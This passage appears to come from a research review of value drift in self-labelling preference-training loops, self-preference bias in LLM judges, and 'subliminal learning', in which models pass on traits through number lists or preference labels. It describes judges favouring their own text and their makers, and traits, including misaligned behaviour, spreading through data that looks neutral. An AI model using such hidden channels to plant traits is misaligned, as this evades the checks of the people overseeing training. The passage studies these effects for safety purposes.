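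Preference training on standard datasets usually changed stances much less, but there were exceptions. On climate change, for example, training on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.27. The largest changes came from preference pairs the researchers built to take opposite positions, but the size of the change still depended on the training method. When the labels favoured support for immigration, SimPO raised the Llama model's probability of a supportive stance by 0.15, far less than DPO did.

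Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but no reinforcement learning, to the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models' results on a range of safety tests closely resembled those of the finished products. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

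*Value Drifts* suggests that a model's own preference labels could change its stance only if the two answers in a pair take different positions and the model, as judge, consistently favours one position. The study didn't test this directly, because none of its labels were self-generated.

Pairs like that may be scarce when one policy writes both answers. If a model supports immigration in 90% of its answers, a set of four will contain both a supportive answer and some other stance only 34% of the time. At 99%, the figure is 4%. As a loop strengthens a stance, it therefore produces fewer of the disagreeing pairs it needs to strengthen that stance further. Reversing the stance later also becomes harder, because other stances hardly ever appear.

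### A model's own rankings from round to round

*CREAM*, by Wang and colleagues, is the only one of these studies to train a model on preference labels it made itself. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on about 3,400 human-written examples, then had it rank five answers to each question by implicit reward. They used the best and worst answers as a training pair. After each round, they compared the new model's ranking of the answers with the previous version's.

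| Models compared | Method | Pairs of answers in the same order | Same best and worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the first self-labelled round | Ordinary self-rewarding | 39% | 3% |
| | *CREAM* | 73% | 19% |
| Before and after the second | Ordinary self-rewarding | 46% | 12% |
| | *CREAM* | 92% | 59% |

Two unrelated rankings would agree on half the pairs and pick the same best and worst of five answers 5% of the time. After one ordinary round, the model therefore agreed with its predecessor slightly less often than chance would predict. At least in this small model, a label mostly reflected what one version preferred rather than a preference that lasted across rounds.

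Unstable rankings make it harder for a value to build up, because one round can undo what the last one did. But a value might still build up if the model reversed its judgments on most matters while consistently preferring, say, the more deferential answer. Wang and colleagues measured ranking agreement and accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not values, so their results can't show whether this happened.

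The *CREAM* method improved accuracy, although more consistent rankings aren't necessarily better, since successive versions of a model can share a bias. Over two rounds, Llama 3's average rose from 80.2% to 83.4% with *CREAM*, compared with 80.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. The weaker Llama 2's average rose slightly with *CREAM*, from 49.4% to 50.5%, but fell to 40.1% with ordinary self-rewarding.

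### Distance from the initial model

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide slow drift. If a model moves by 0.03 on some scale in every round and always in the same direction, each step looks harmless, but the total after 20 rounds is 0.6. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, therefore measure drift from the initial model. Their Goal Drift Index combines four changes in the model's answers:

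0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × statistical distribution + 0.21 × layout + 0.12 × wording

The researchers weighted the drift index to match human judgments of which answers had drifted. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly revise its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. They gave the model feedback from task scores and rule checks through a new prompt, so the experiment used no preference labels. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm level of 0.44. Readers should treat the paper's numbers with some caution, because it reports that 27.5% of tasks reached a stable result in one place and 91.5% in another.

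The index sensibly uses the initial model as its reference point, but it doesn't measure values. Adding "not" to "you should tell your sister" reverses the advice but barely changes the wording or layout. Turning the same advice into a bulleted list changes the layout a great deal without changing the value it expresses. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that a small distance from the initial model isn't reassuring if that model already had bad values.

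### Why the results differ

| Study | Source of the training signal | Where the value came from | Starting point of each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | The model's own text, without labels | Seed data | Usually the initial model |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | A rule that favours the newest model | Seed data | The latest or the initial model |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | The model's own predictions after a cue | Refusal from safety training, compliance probably from pretraining | The latest model |
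| Bhatia and colleagues | Existing datasets or a fixed rule | Mostly supervised fine-tuning | No repeated rounds |
| Wang and colleagues | The model's implicit reward | Not measured | The latest model |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Task scores and rule checks | Not measured | The latest revision |

The largest changes over repeated rounds occurred when training both continued from the latest model and kept pushing it in the same direction. In the DPO experiments, that push came from always comparing the newest model with an older one. In self-distillation, it came from the cue's effect on the teacher. Plain imitation has no such push, which helps explain why traits persisted or faded even in models that Roe and colleagues never restarted. Rankings that change from round to round would also weaken the push.

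Whether a loop looks stable can also depend on what is measured. The self-distilled models, for example, kept their mathematics scores while losing their refusals. Roe and colleagues looked for growth in the trait they had planted, so they could have counted a run as stable even if it had acquired an unrelated habit.

None of the three views fits these results perfectly. Planted traits often faded, as the pretraining view would predict, and this resembles the return to the prior in iterated learning. But each round of imitation usually restarted from the initial model, which makes fading more likely. Under continued DPO, selection made a faint trait prominent, as the third view holds it can, but the trait came from the seed data.

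### How to detect a value that nobody planted

A convincing test would need self-made preference labels, measurements of many values and many repeated runs. *CREAM* uses self-made labels, *Value Drifts* takes a broad set of measurements, and Roe and colleagues do the repeated runs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to finding an unplanted change, but they tested for one behaviour chosen in advance.

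Researchers could combine these designs by starting with ordinary seed data and no planted trait, then testing the model before the first round and after every round on questions not used in the loop. They should measure both the answers the policy writes and the choices the model's own judge makes between answers that differ in only one value. A fixed outside judge should score the policy's answers, because a change in the model's own judge could hide a change in its policy.

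Researchers would also need to look at the spread between runs, not just the average. Suppose 10 of 20 runs become 30 points more deferential and the other 10 become 30 points less deferential. The average change is zero, and a test that counts only increases would miss half the runs. A spread much wider than the difference between two measurements of the same model would show that chance inside the loop had changed the value.

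Swapping the seed data and the base model would help to trace a value's source, even if the seed had planted it too weakly to measure at the start. Three other kinds of run could separate causes within the loop:

- Random labels would show what the training procedure does without the model's verdicts.
- A judge with frozen weights would show whether changes in the judge matter.
- Restarting each round would show whether the value depends on changes building up in the weights.

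If researchers test 66 values and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they should expect about three to appear to change by chance. They would therefore have to confirm any apparent change in fresh runs.

A fixed list can't include a value nobody has thought of. To find one, researchers could show people answers from before and after training, without revealing which are which, and ask them to describe any consistent difference. They could then turn each description into a measurement and test it on answers from new runs.

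## What a judge's preference for its own text adds

When a language model compares its own answer with another model's, it often chooses its own, sometimes because its answer is better. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. In most self-labelling loops the model judges only its own answers, so this bias could give the labels a preference that neither the seed data nor the judge's prompt contains. Whether it does depends on what the judge responds to, which might be the author, the wording or the content.

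### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as the answer's true quality plus a bias towards the judge's own text. In the Bradley-Terry model, this gives:

P(the judge chooses its own answer) = σ(quality gap + bias)

An unbiased judge would choose that answer with probability σ(quality gap). The difference between the actual judge's probability and this one, averaged over many questions, measures the bias. If the quality gap and the bias are both 0.4, the judge chooses its own answer 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose it 60% of the time. The bias therefore accounts for 9 of the 19 percentage points by which the judge's choices differ from an even split.

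The quality of open-ended answers is hard to observe directly, so the researchers used the combined verdict of three other models. This verdict matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 test pairs. By this standard, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no favouritism when it compared its answers with a Llama model's. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the three outside models chose them 54.5% of the time.

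### Early explanations: recognition and familiarity

Two papers from 2024 proposed the explanations for self-preference that later work has tested. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model was then shown pairs of summaries and asked, in separate tests, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 told its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with self-recognition.

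That pattern suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. They also labelled each summary with its author. Swapping the labels reversed the two GPT models' preferences on one dataset but made no clear difference on the other.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human votes 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

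The researchers explained the bias by familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict a text. If the model gives each word a probability of one in eight, for example, the perplexity is 8. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and by about as much whether or not the model had written it. On this account, a judge favours its own text because it finds that text the most predictable, and it needn't recognise the text as its own. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so their explanation remains untested on the model that showed the strongest bias.

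### What remains after correcting for quality

Undeserved preferences are easy to identify when questions have known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers to mathematical, factual and coding questions with those of seven other models. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because its solution was seldom the wrong one in these pairs.

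Even the 86% may not reflect favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their version of the mathematics test, the same Qwen model chose its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time. Only the difference, about 20 points, depends on who wrote the answer, and that estimate comes from just 20 problems.

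Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. It removed about 99% of the effect on mathematics problems, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about truthfulness. Value judgments probably have more in common with the open-ended tasks, where more of the bias remained, but for those tasks the researchers relied on other models to decide which answer was better.

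Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only pairs of answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose one outside answer over another in the same way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias.

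Studies also disagree about whether larger models are fairer judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, the bias was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But Yang and colleagues found that several of the most capable judges were strongly biased, and the Qwen results on mathematics suggest that strong models are especially likely to favour their own mistakes. The studies disagree partly because they measure bias differently. As a judge makes fewer mistakes, its average bias over all questions falls, but its bias on the mistakes it still makes can rise.

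### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeat this 30 times. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The models then rated all the selections. Without author labels, their preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely varied their scores.

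The models rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The difference was the same whichever model had actually made the selection.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match pleasant and unpleasant words with "GPT" or "Gemini", and varied what the prompt said about the model's identity. When the prompt didn't mention its identity, the model favoured GPT 53% of the time, which is consistent with chance. It favoured GPT 94% of the time when the prompt said it was ChatGPT, and less than 1% of the time when the prompt said it was Gemini. Across 72 experiments, similar preferences extended to the companies that make the models and to those companies' chief executives, and affected evaluations of job candidates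 and AI technologies.

### Preference for related models, and attempts to reduce it

Judges also favour text from models of the same family, such as larger and smaller versions of Llama. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families, with no judge scoring its own text. They compared different judges' support for the same candidates, because comparing one judge's support for its relatives with its support for other candidates mostly measures which family writes well. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons when a Qwen model judged and 54.4% when other models did. For the weaker Yi family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from a related judge, whereas comparing candidates under a single judge would have shown a strong bias in Qwen and none in Yi.

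The gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Per token (a word or part of a word), judges gave text from related models about twice the probability they gave other text. When Awuni and colleagues included this difference in their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They present this as an association, not proof of a cause, but it fits the familiarity explanation, which would still leave part of the effect unexplained.

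Exact marking criteria don't remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained any commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that had failed a criterion if they had written it. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly, as they do when they make preference labels. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

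Other remedies have also helped only partly. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the most biased models. *Beyond the Surface* cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points by rewriting both answers in the same style. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that this can reinforce any bias that most of the judges share. That limitation is serious in a self-labelling loop, because copies of one model share nearly all their biases.

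### When every candidate is the judge's own

Yuan and colleagues' loop compares four answers from the same model, so a general preference for its own text can't decide between them. The prompt doesn't say who wrote the answers, so authorship labels can't affect the judgment either. Familiarity still matters, because some of a model's own answers are more predictable to it than others. One answer may take the model's usual approach, while another may follow from an unlikely early word choice. A judge that favours familiar text will tend to choose the usual approach.

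In loops that mix in answers from an older or stronger model, a judge could also favour the current model's answers over the other model's.

The effect of familiarity on a loop can be calculated. Suppose the judge adds a bonus for familiar text to its usual reward r:

R(y) = r(y) + g · log π_J(y)

Here π_J(y) is the probability that the judge gives to answer y, and g sets the size of the bonus. DPO's exact solution multiplies an answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(R/β). Since exp((g/β) · log π_J) is the same as π_J raised to the power g/β, the new policy is:

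π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · π_J(y)^(g/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose g/β is 0.5 and a model answers in one of two equally good styles, using the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The odds of the first style are 60/40, or 1.5. Because r is the same for both styles, it cancels out of the odds.

If each round continues from the last model, that model is both the reference policy and the judge. So:

new odds = odds × odds^0.5 = odds^1.5

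The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.84, 2.49 and 3.93, so the first style's share rises to 65%, 71% and 80%. After six rounds, its share is 99%.

If each round restarts from the initial model, the reference odds stay at 1.5 and only the judge changes:

new odds = 1.5 × odds^0.5

The share again rises to 65% in the first round, but then to 67% and 68% in the next two. It levels off at about 69%, where the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 and so equal 1.5 times their own square root.

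| Start of each round | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Latest model | 65% | 71% | 80% | Approaches 100% |
| Initial model | Latest model | 65% | 67% | 68% | 69% |
| Latest model | Initial model | 65% | 69% | 73% | Approaches 100% |

The last row shows that freezing the judge only slows the growth, because the same bonus still accumulates in the policy. Restarting works better, but only while g is smaller than β. The final odds are then the starting odds raised to the power 1/(1 − g/β). When g/β is 0.9, that power is 10 and the share reaches 98%. When g is equal to or larger than β, the share keeps rising toward 100%.

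A bonus of this size would be hard to notice in the judge's verdicts. If β is 0.1, g is only 0.05, and an answer twice as probable as its rival would win 50.9% of comparisons instead of 50%. DPO magnifies this slight preference because a small β only weakly penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the labels record the judge's exact probabilities without sampling error, and that g stays constant. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which would slow the growth, while hard labels would speed it up. None of the self-preference measurements above gives a value for g in a self-labelling loop, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The contrast between continuing and restarting agrees with Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, although their labels came from a fixed rule rather than a judge.

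The bonus can also make a worse style win. Suppose the second style is better, and quality alone would increase its odds by 10% each round. Without the bonus, it would overtake the first style in the fifth round. With the bonus and continued training, the first style's share rises to 63%, 66% and 71%. A judge that penalizes familiar text would have the opposite effect. With g/β at −0.5, the first style's share would fall to 55% and then 53%, approaching an even split.

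### When a taste for the familiar becomes a value

A judge's preference for a particular phrasing concerns form, not values. For example, a judge may consistently favour answers that begin by restating the question, but that preference disappears if someone edits the opening.

When a judge prefers answers because their moral stance is familiar, its labels contain value content, even though familiarity is a poor reason for the ranking. Suppose people ask a model whether to give up a job to care for a parent, move closer to a lonely brother or lend money to a cousin. The model puts family duty first in 60% of its answers and the person's own plans first in the rest. If the judge ranks the duty answers higher across many such dilemmas because it finds them more predictable, its labels favor family duty.

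In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of "the blue items" without saying which. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave some common examples, while GPT-3.5 simply listed blue things. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. GPT-4's opening might reflect a verbal habit or a preference for admitting limits. One example can't settle which, but if GPT-4 prefers admitting limits, it should also favor answers that do so in unfamiliar words, whereas a verbal habit wouldn't lead it to favor them.

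Loyalty to a company also counts as a value if it influences verdicts across many subjects. Lehr and colleagues' results suggest how it could enter a loop in which one model writes every candidate answer. If the system prompt tells the judge which model it is, and the questions concern AI companies or their products, the judge can favour answers that praise its maker, even if the seed data never mentions the company.

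A judge's preference for certain phrasing can even create a value in the policy. If answers that favour family duty tend to use stock phrases, a judge that selects only for those phrases will still mark most of those answers as winners. DPO then makes the policy more formulaic and more inclined towards duty, so the stance is a hitchhiker in Soubki and colleagues' sense.

### Does the bias only amplify what is already common?

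Someone who thinks a closed loop adds nothing can cite the formula. If the two styles start at exactly 50%, they stay there, and the more common of two equally good answers always stays more common. The bias therefore seems only to make common answers more common, as sharpening does. On this reading, the model already had a 60% leaning towards family duty, and the loop only exaggerated it.

This is right about individual answers, but it doesn't always hold for stances, because a stance covers many possible answers. The loop can favour a less common stance if the model words it more consistently. Suppose 60% of the model's answers support family duty, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and the other 40% take the opposite stance, spread evenly over only 100. Each duty answer then has a probability of 0.06%, and each opposing answer has 0.4%. The opposing answers are therefore more familiar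 to the judge. The share of duty answers falls from 60% to 37% in the first round and, if training continues from that model, to 12% in the second.

A model can produce one stance more often than another without rating it higher. It may favour duty in 60% of its answers because that is roughly how often people do so in its pretraining text, and still rate both stances equally when it compares them under a neutral judge prompt. A bias towards familiar text would make it rank the more frequent stance higher. The bias and the frequencies were both in the starting state, but the judgment that duty matters more need not have been in either the seed data or the pretraining text.

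### Evidence on moral and political answers

We don't know whether judges favour moral stances because they are familiar. Wataoka and colleagues warn that self-preference could promote particular ideologies, but they didn't test this. Pombal and colleagues provide slightly closer evidence from medical conversations, where they found more self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. When to send someone to hospital depends partly on how much caution is right. However, the result shows only that judges were too generous to their own answers, not that they preferred a particular degree of caution.

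In the experiment on story elements, each model consistently favoured certain content when choosing, but in the blind ratings it didn't score selections higher for matching those choices. If moral stances work the same way, a model could often express a stance without favouring it as a judge. But every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so the experiment didn't test differences in wording, which may account for most of familiarity's effect.

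Studies of political content have asked other questions. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges with different political leanings scored how far left or right each answer was, and agreed closely (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Judges who agree on an answer's political position may still disagree about its quality. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures whether models favour particular countries in international conflicts, avoids self-preference by using a judge from a company whose models it doesn't test. A second judge from another family produced consistent rankings of the models.

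Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed with one another when they didn't know the source. When the prompt attributed a statement to a Chinese person, all four agreed with it less, and the drop was especially large for the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Information about an author can therefore change a judge's verdict on contested subjects, and the change doesn't always favour the judge's own country of origin. A loop that hides authorship would avoid this effect, but the judge could still be influenced by familiar wording.

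A direct test would vary stance and wording separately. For each of many dilemmas, researchers could write two opposing stances, each in one version with wording the judge assigns high probability and another with wording it assigns low probability. The judge would then compare all four versions. If it chose the more probable wording regardless of stance, the preference would concern style. If it kept choosing the stance that the policy expresses more often, even in improbable wording, the preference would concern content. Researchers could then test whether familiarity caused that preference by fine-tuning the policy to express the other stance more often, without any examples of judging, and checking whether the verdicts shifted toward that stance.

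## Whether labels can pass on a trait that the text never states

When a judge ranks answers by their moral stance, readers can look for that stance in the winners and losers. Other traits can spread without leaving visible signs in the text. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can acquire another model's favourite animal from lists of numbers. If preference labels work the same way, a set of labels could look free of a value and still move a model towards it.

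### Traits in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, in its system prompt that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers threw away any reply that contained anything else. They trained a copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the prompt. Afterwards it named owls as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's lists. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

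The likely reason is that all of a model's behaviours share the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student model that starts from its teacher's weights moves towards the teacher when it trains on the teacher's output, even if that output is unrelated to the trait.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found that it varies widely by model and trait. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored him, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. The effect was smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. Qwen became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after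 training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

In all these experiments, the teacher wrote the training text. In a self-labelling loop, the policy writes the text and the judge only compares or scores it, so the judge has much less opportunity to pass on a trait. Two studies from 2026 tested whether it still can.

### A judge that chooses between lists

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write five continuations of each number list. A second copy of the model served as judge. They measured how probable each continuation was to the judge under a prompt about loving cats, and again under a neutral prompt:

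score = log P(list | cat prompt) − log P(list | neutral prompt)

The continuations with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair. One student trained on these pairs, and another trained on the same pairs with the winners and losers reversed. The researchers then used 50 differently worded questions to ask both students which of five animals was their favourite. They repeated the experiment with lions and pandas.

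The table shows how much more the student with the original labels favoured the judge's animal than the student with reversed labels did. The paper doesn't give the units. In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the same judge. (Fine-tuning here means imitating only the winners, or only the losers in the reversed version.)

| Judge's animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
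|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

After one round of DPO, the student with the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than its counterpart did on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas. Both students had read the same lists, so the direction of the labels is the obvious explanation for the cat and lion results. But the researchers seem to have trained only one student of each kind, so these percentages measure consistency across questions and don't show whether repeated runs would give similar results.

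The abstract reports that the effect strengthens over rounds. That is true of fine-tuning, but with DPO it weakened for all three animals.

The paper describes the labels as carrying one bit per pair, which understates what the judge contributed, because the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five lists, which comes to 4.3 bits. Yuan and colleagues' loop, which keeps the best and worst of four answers, allows 3.6 bits by the same calculation.

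A more serious caveat is that the scores subtract a neutral judge's score. Most of what makes a list probable has nothing to do with cats, and the subtraction removes nearly all of it. Ordinary judges don't make this correction. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the cat-prompted judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences", the student trained on the original labels gave cats a lower probability than the student trained on reversed labels on every question. In the same comparison for lions and pandas, the student with the original labels gave the animal a higher probability on only 12% and 34% of questions. The paper treats this as a failure to pass on the trait. The result for cats is so lopsided that the labels may have moved the preference in the wrong direction, although chance differences between the two training runs could also explain it.

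### Scores from a single judge

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) replaced the neutral judge with the same model as the student, given a preference for one animal by a system prompt or by fine-tuning. The students, a Llama model and a Qwen model with between one and two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The student made eight attempts at each prompt, and the judge scored each one by the log-probability it assigned to the list. Training then favoured attempts that scored above their group's average. This method, group relative policy optimization, is now common in training language models.

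Each comparison used two students that started with the same weights and prompts but had judges with different favorite animals, such as elephants and tigers. Subtracting one student's change from the other's leaves only what depends on the judge's animal. There were 48 combinations of two student models, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two combinations because too few lists followed the rules, and ran each of the other 46 with 8 to 28 pairs of students.

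Seventeen combinations showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of them may be a false alarm. In all 17, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, including six combinations that involved only numbers.

The effects were small. In those 17 combinations, the student's odds of naming one animal over the other ended 2% to 18% higher under the judge that favored it than under the judge that favored the other. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 combinations. Choices shifted in two of them, by less than two percentage points, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

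An intervention gives the best evidence that the judge's trait caused the transfer. In two combinations, the researchers scored every list with both judges and rewarded students only with the average of the two scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

### Four stages between the judge and the student

Kim and Choi explain why transfer occurred in some combinations and not others by dividing it into four stages:

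1. **Emission:** the trait has to affect the judge's scores. Judges that loved elephants slightly favoured invented words sharing letters with "elephant", and each animal prompt slightly favoured larger or smaller numbers.
2. **Absorption:** the lists the judge favours have to be ones that also move the student's preference towards the animal when they become more probable.
3. **Transfer:** these small movements have to add up over 80 training steps, while the student's lists keep changing.
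4. **Behaviour:** the shift has to reach the words the student would use in an answer.

For the first training step, approximately:

change in preference = η × (sum over lists of A × k)

Here η is the step size and A is a list's score relative to its group. The last term, k, is how much making the list more probable also moves the student towards preferring the animal. If the lists favoured by an elephant-loving judge are as likely to have a negative k as a positive one, the sum is about zero, even if the trait shows clearly in the scores. As in the Price equation, the change in the trait depends on the covariance between a list's score and its effect on the trait.

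The connection between a list and an animal depends on the student's weights, which explains Kim and Choi's results with judges built on other models. These judges' scores still reflected their animals in 45 of 46 combinations, but they favoured different lists. The animal-dependent part of their scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the same part of the usual judge's scores. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination with a judge from the other model family, or in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, some from the student's own family. The tests could have missed small effects, but pooled across combinations, transfer was clearly stronger when judge and student were the same model.

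Some of what the labels pass on may be an association with a word rather than a preference. The researchers tried three prompts for the judge in each of six combinations. Transfer occurred in five combinations when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, in three when it said the judge hated the animal, and in two when it said only that the judge had read about the animal.

Kim and Choi also used judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, traits that are closer to values than a favourite animal is. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. After 80 steps, six of 12 combinations showed clear transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it, so the direction of a hidden effect isn't guaranteed either. In the largest shift, Qwen became more likely to describe its own manner as harsh, though choices between paired descriptions moved by at most about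 one percentage point.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact of the training method?

Most experiments on subliminal learning use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect grew and then shrank as the rank increased, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was a fragile product of LoRA.

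Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the rise and fall to using one learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Full training also passed on the trait strongly when there were 500,000 different lists, but repeating a small set many times wasn't a substitute for new lists.

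Feng and colleagues suggest that learning a love of cats is a simple way for a model to fit many lists, whereas memorising them gets more complicated with each one. Restricting the training or adding data favours the simpler solution. They reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is.

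Other researchers have found the effect without LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo observed it after training all the weights of Pythia, a small open model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher with a preference for cats had all their weights trained and generated cats more often than the original model did. LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it makes the effect much easier to produce with small datasets.

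Nief and colleagues also found that a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves up to 50% of the time when it was trained and tested under the same system prompt. Without that prompt, the figure was about 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. Feng and colleagues used matching prompts in training and testing, so their results don't contradict this finding. A developer who tests a model under a different prompt from the one used in training could easily miss an acquired trait.

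Transfer also depends less on a shared starting model than early work suggested. Tang and colleagues found transfer through numbers between models with different initial weights, training data or architectures, though it was usually much weaker. They also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and Choi's null result, because the student received far more information than one score per list and could learn directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing those names eliminated nearly all transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one.

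Feng and colleagues' most relevant result for self-labelling comes from training a small OLMo model with DPO. They chose pairs from existing preference datasets in which a prompt about loving owls made the preferred response relatively more probable. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer, and at 0.02 there was hardly any. In the earlier calculation about familiar wording, a higher β slowed the growth of the unwanted tendency. A developer who raises β to keep a loop stable may therefore reduce one side effect but strengthen another.

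### Searching for a trait that readers can't see

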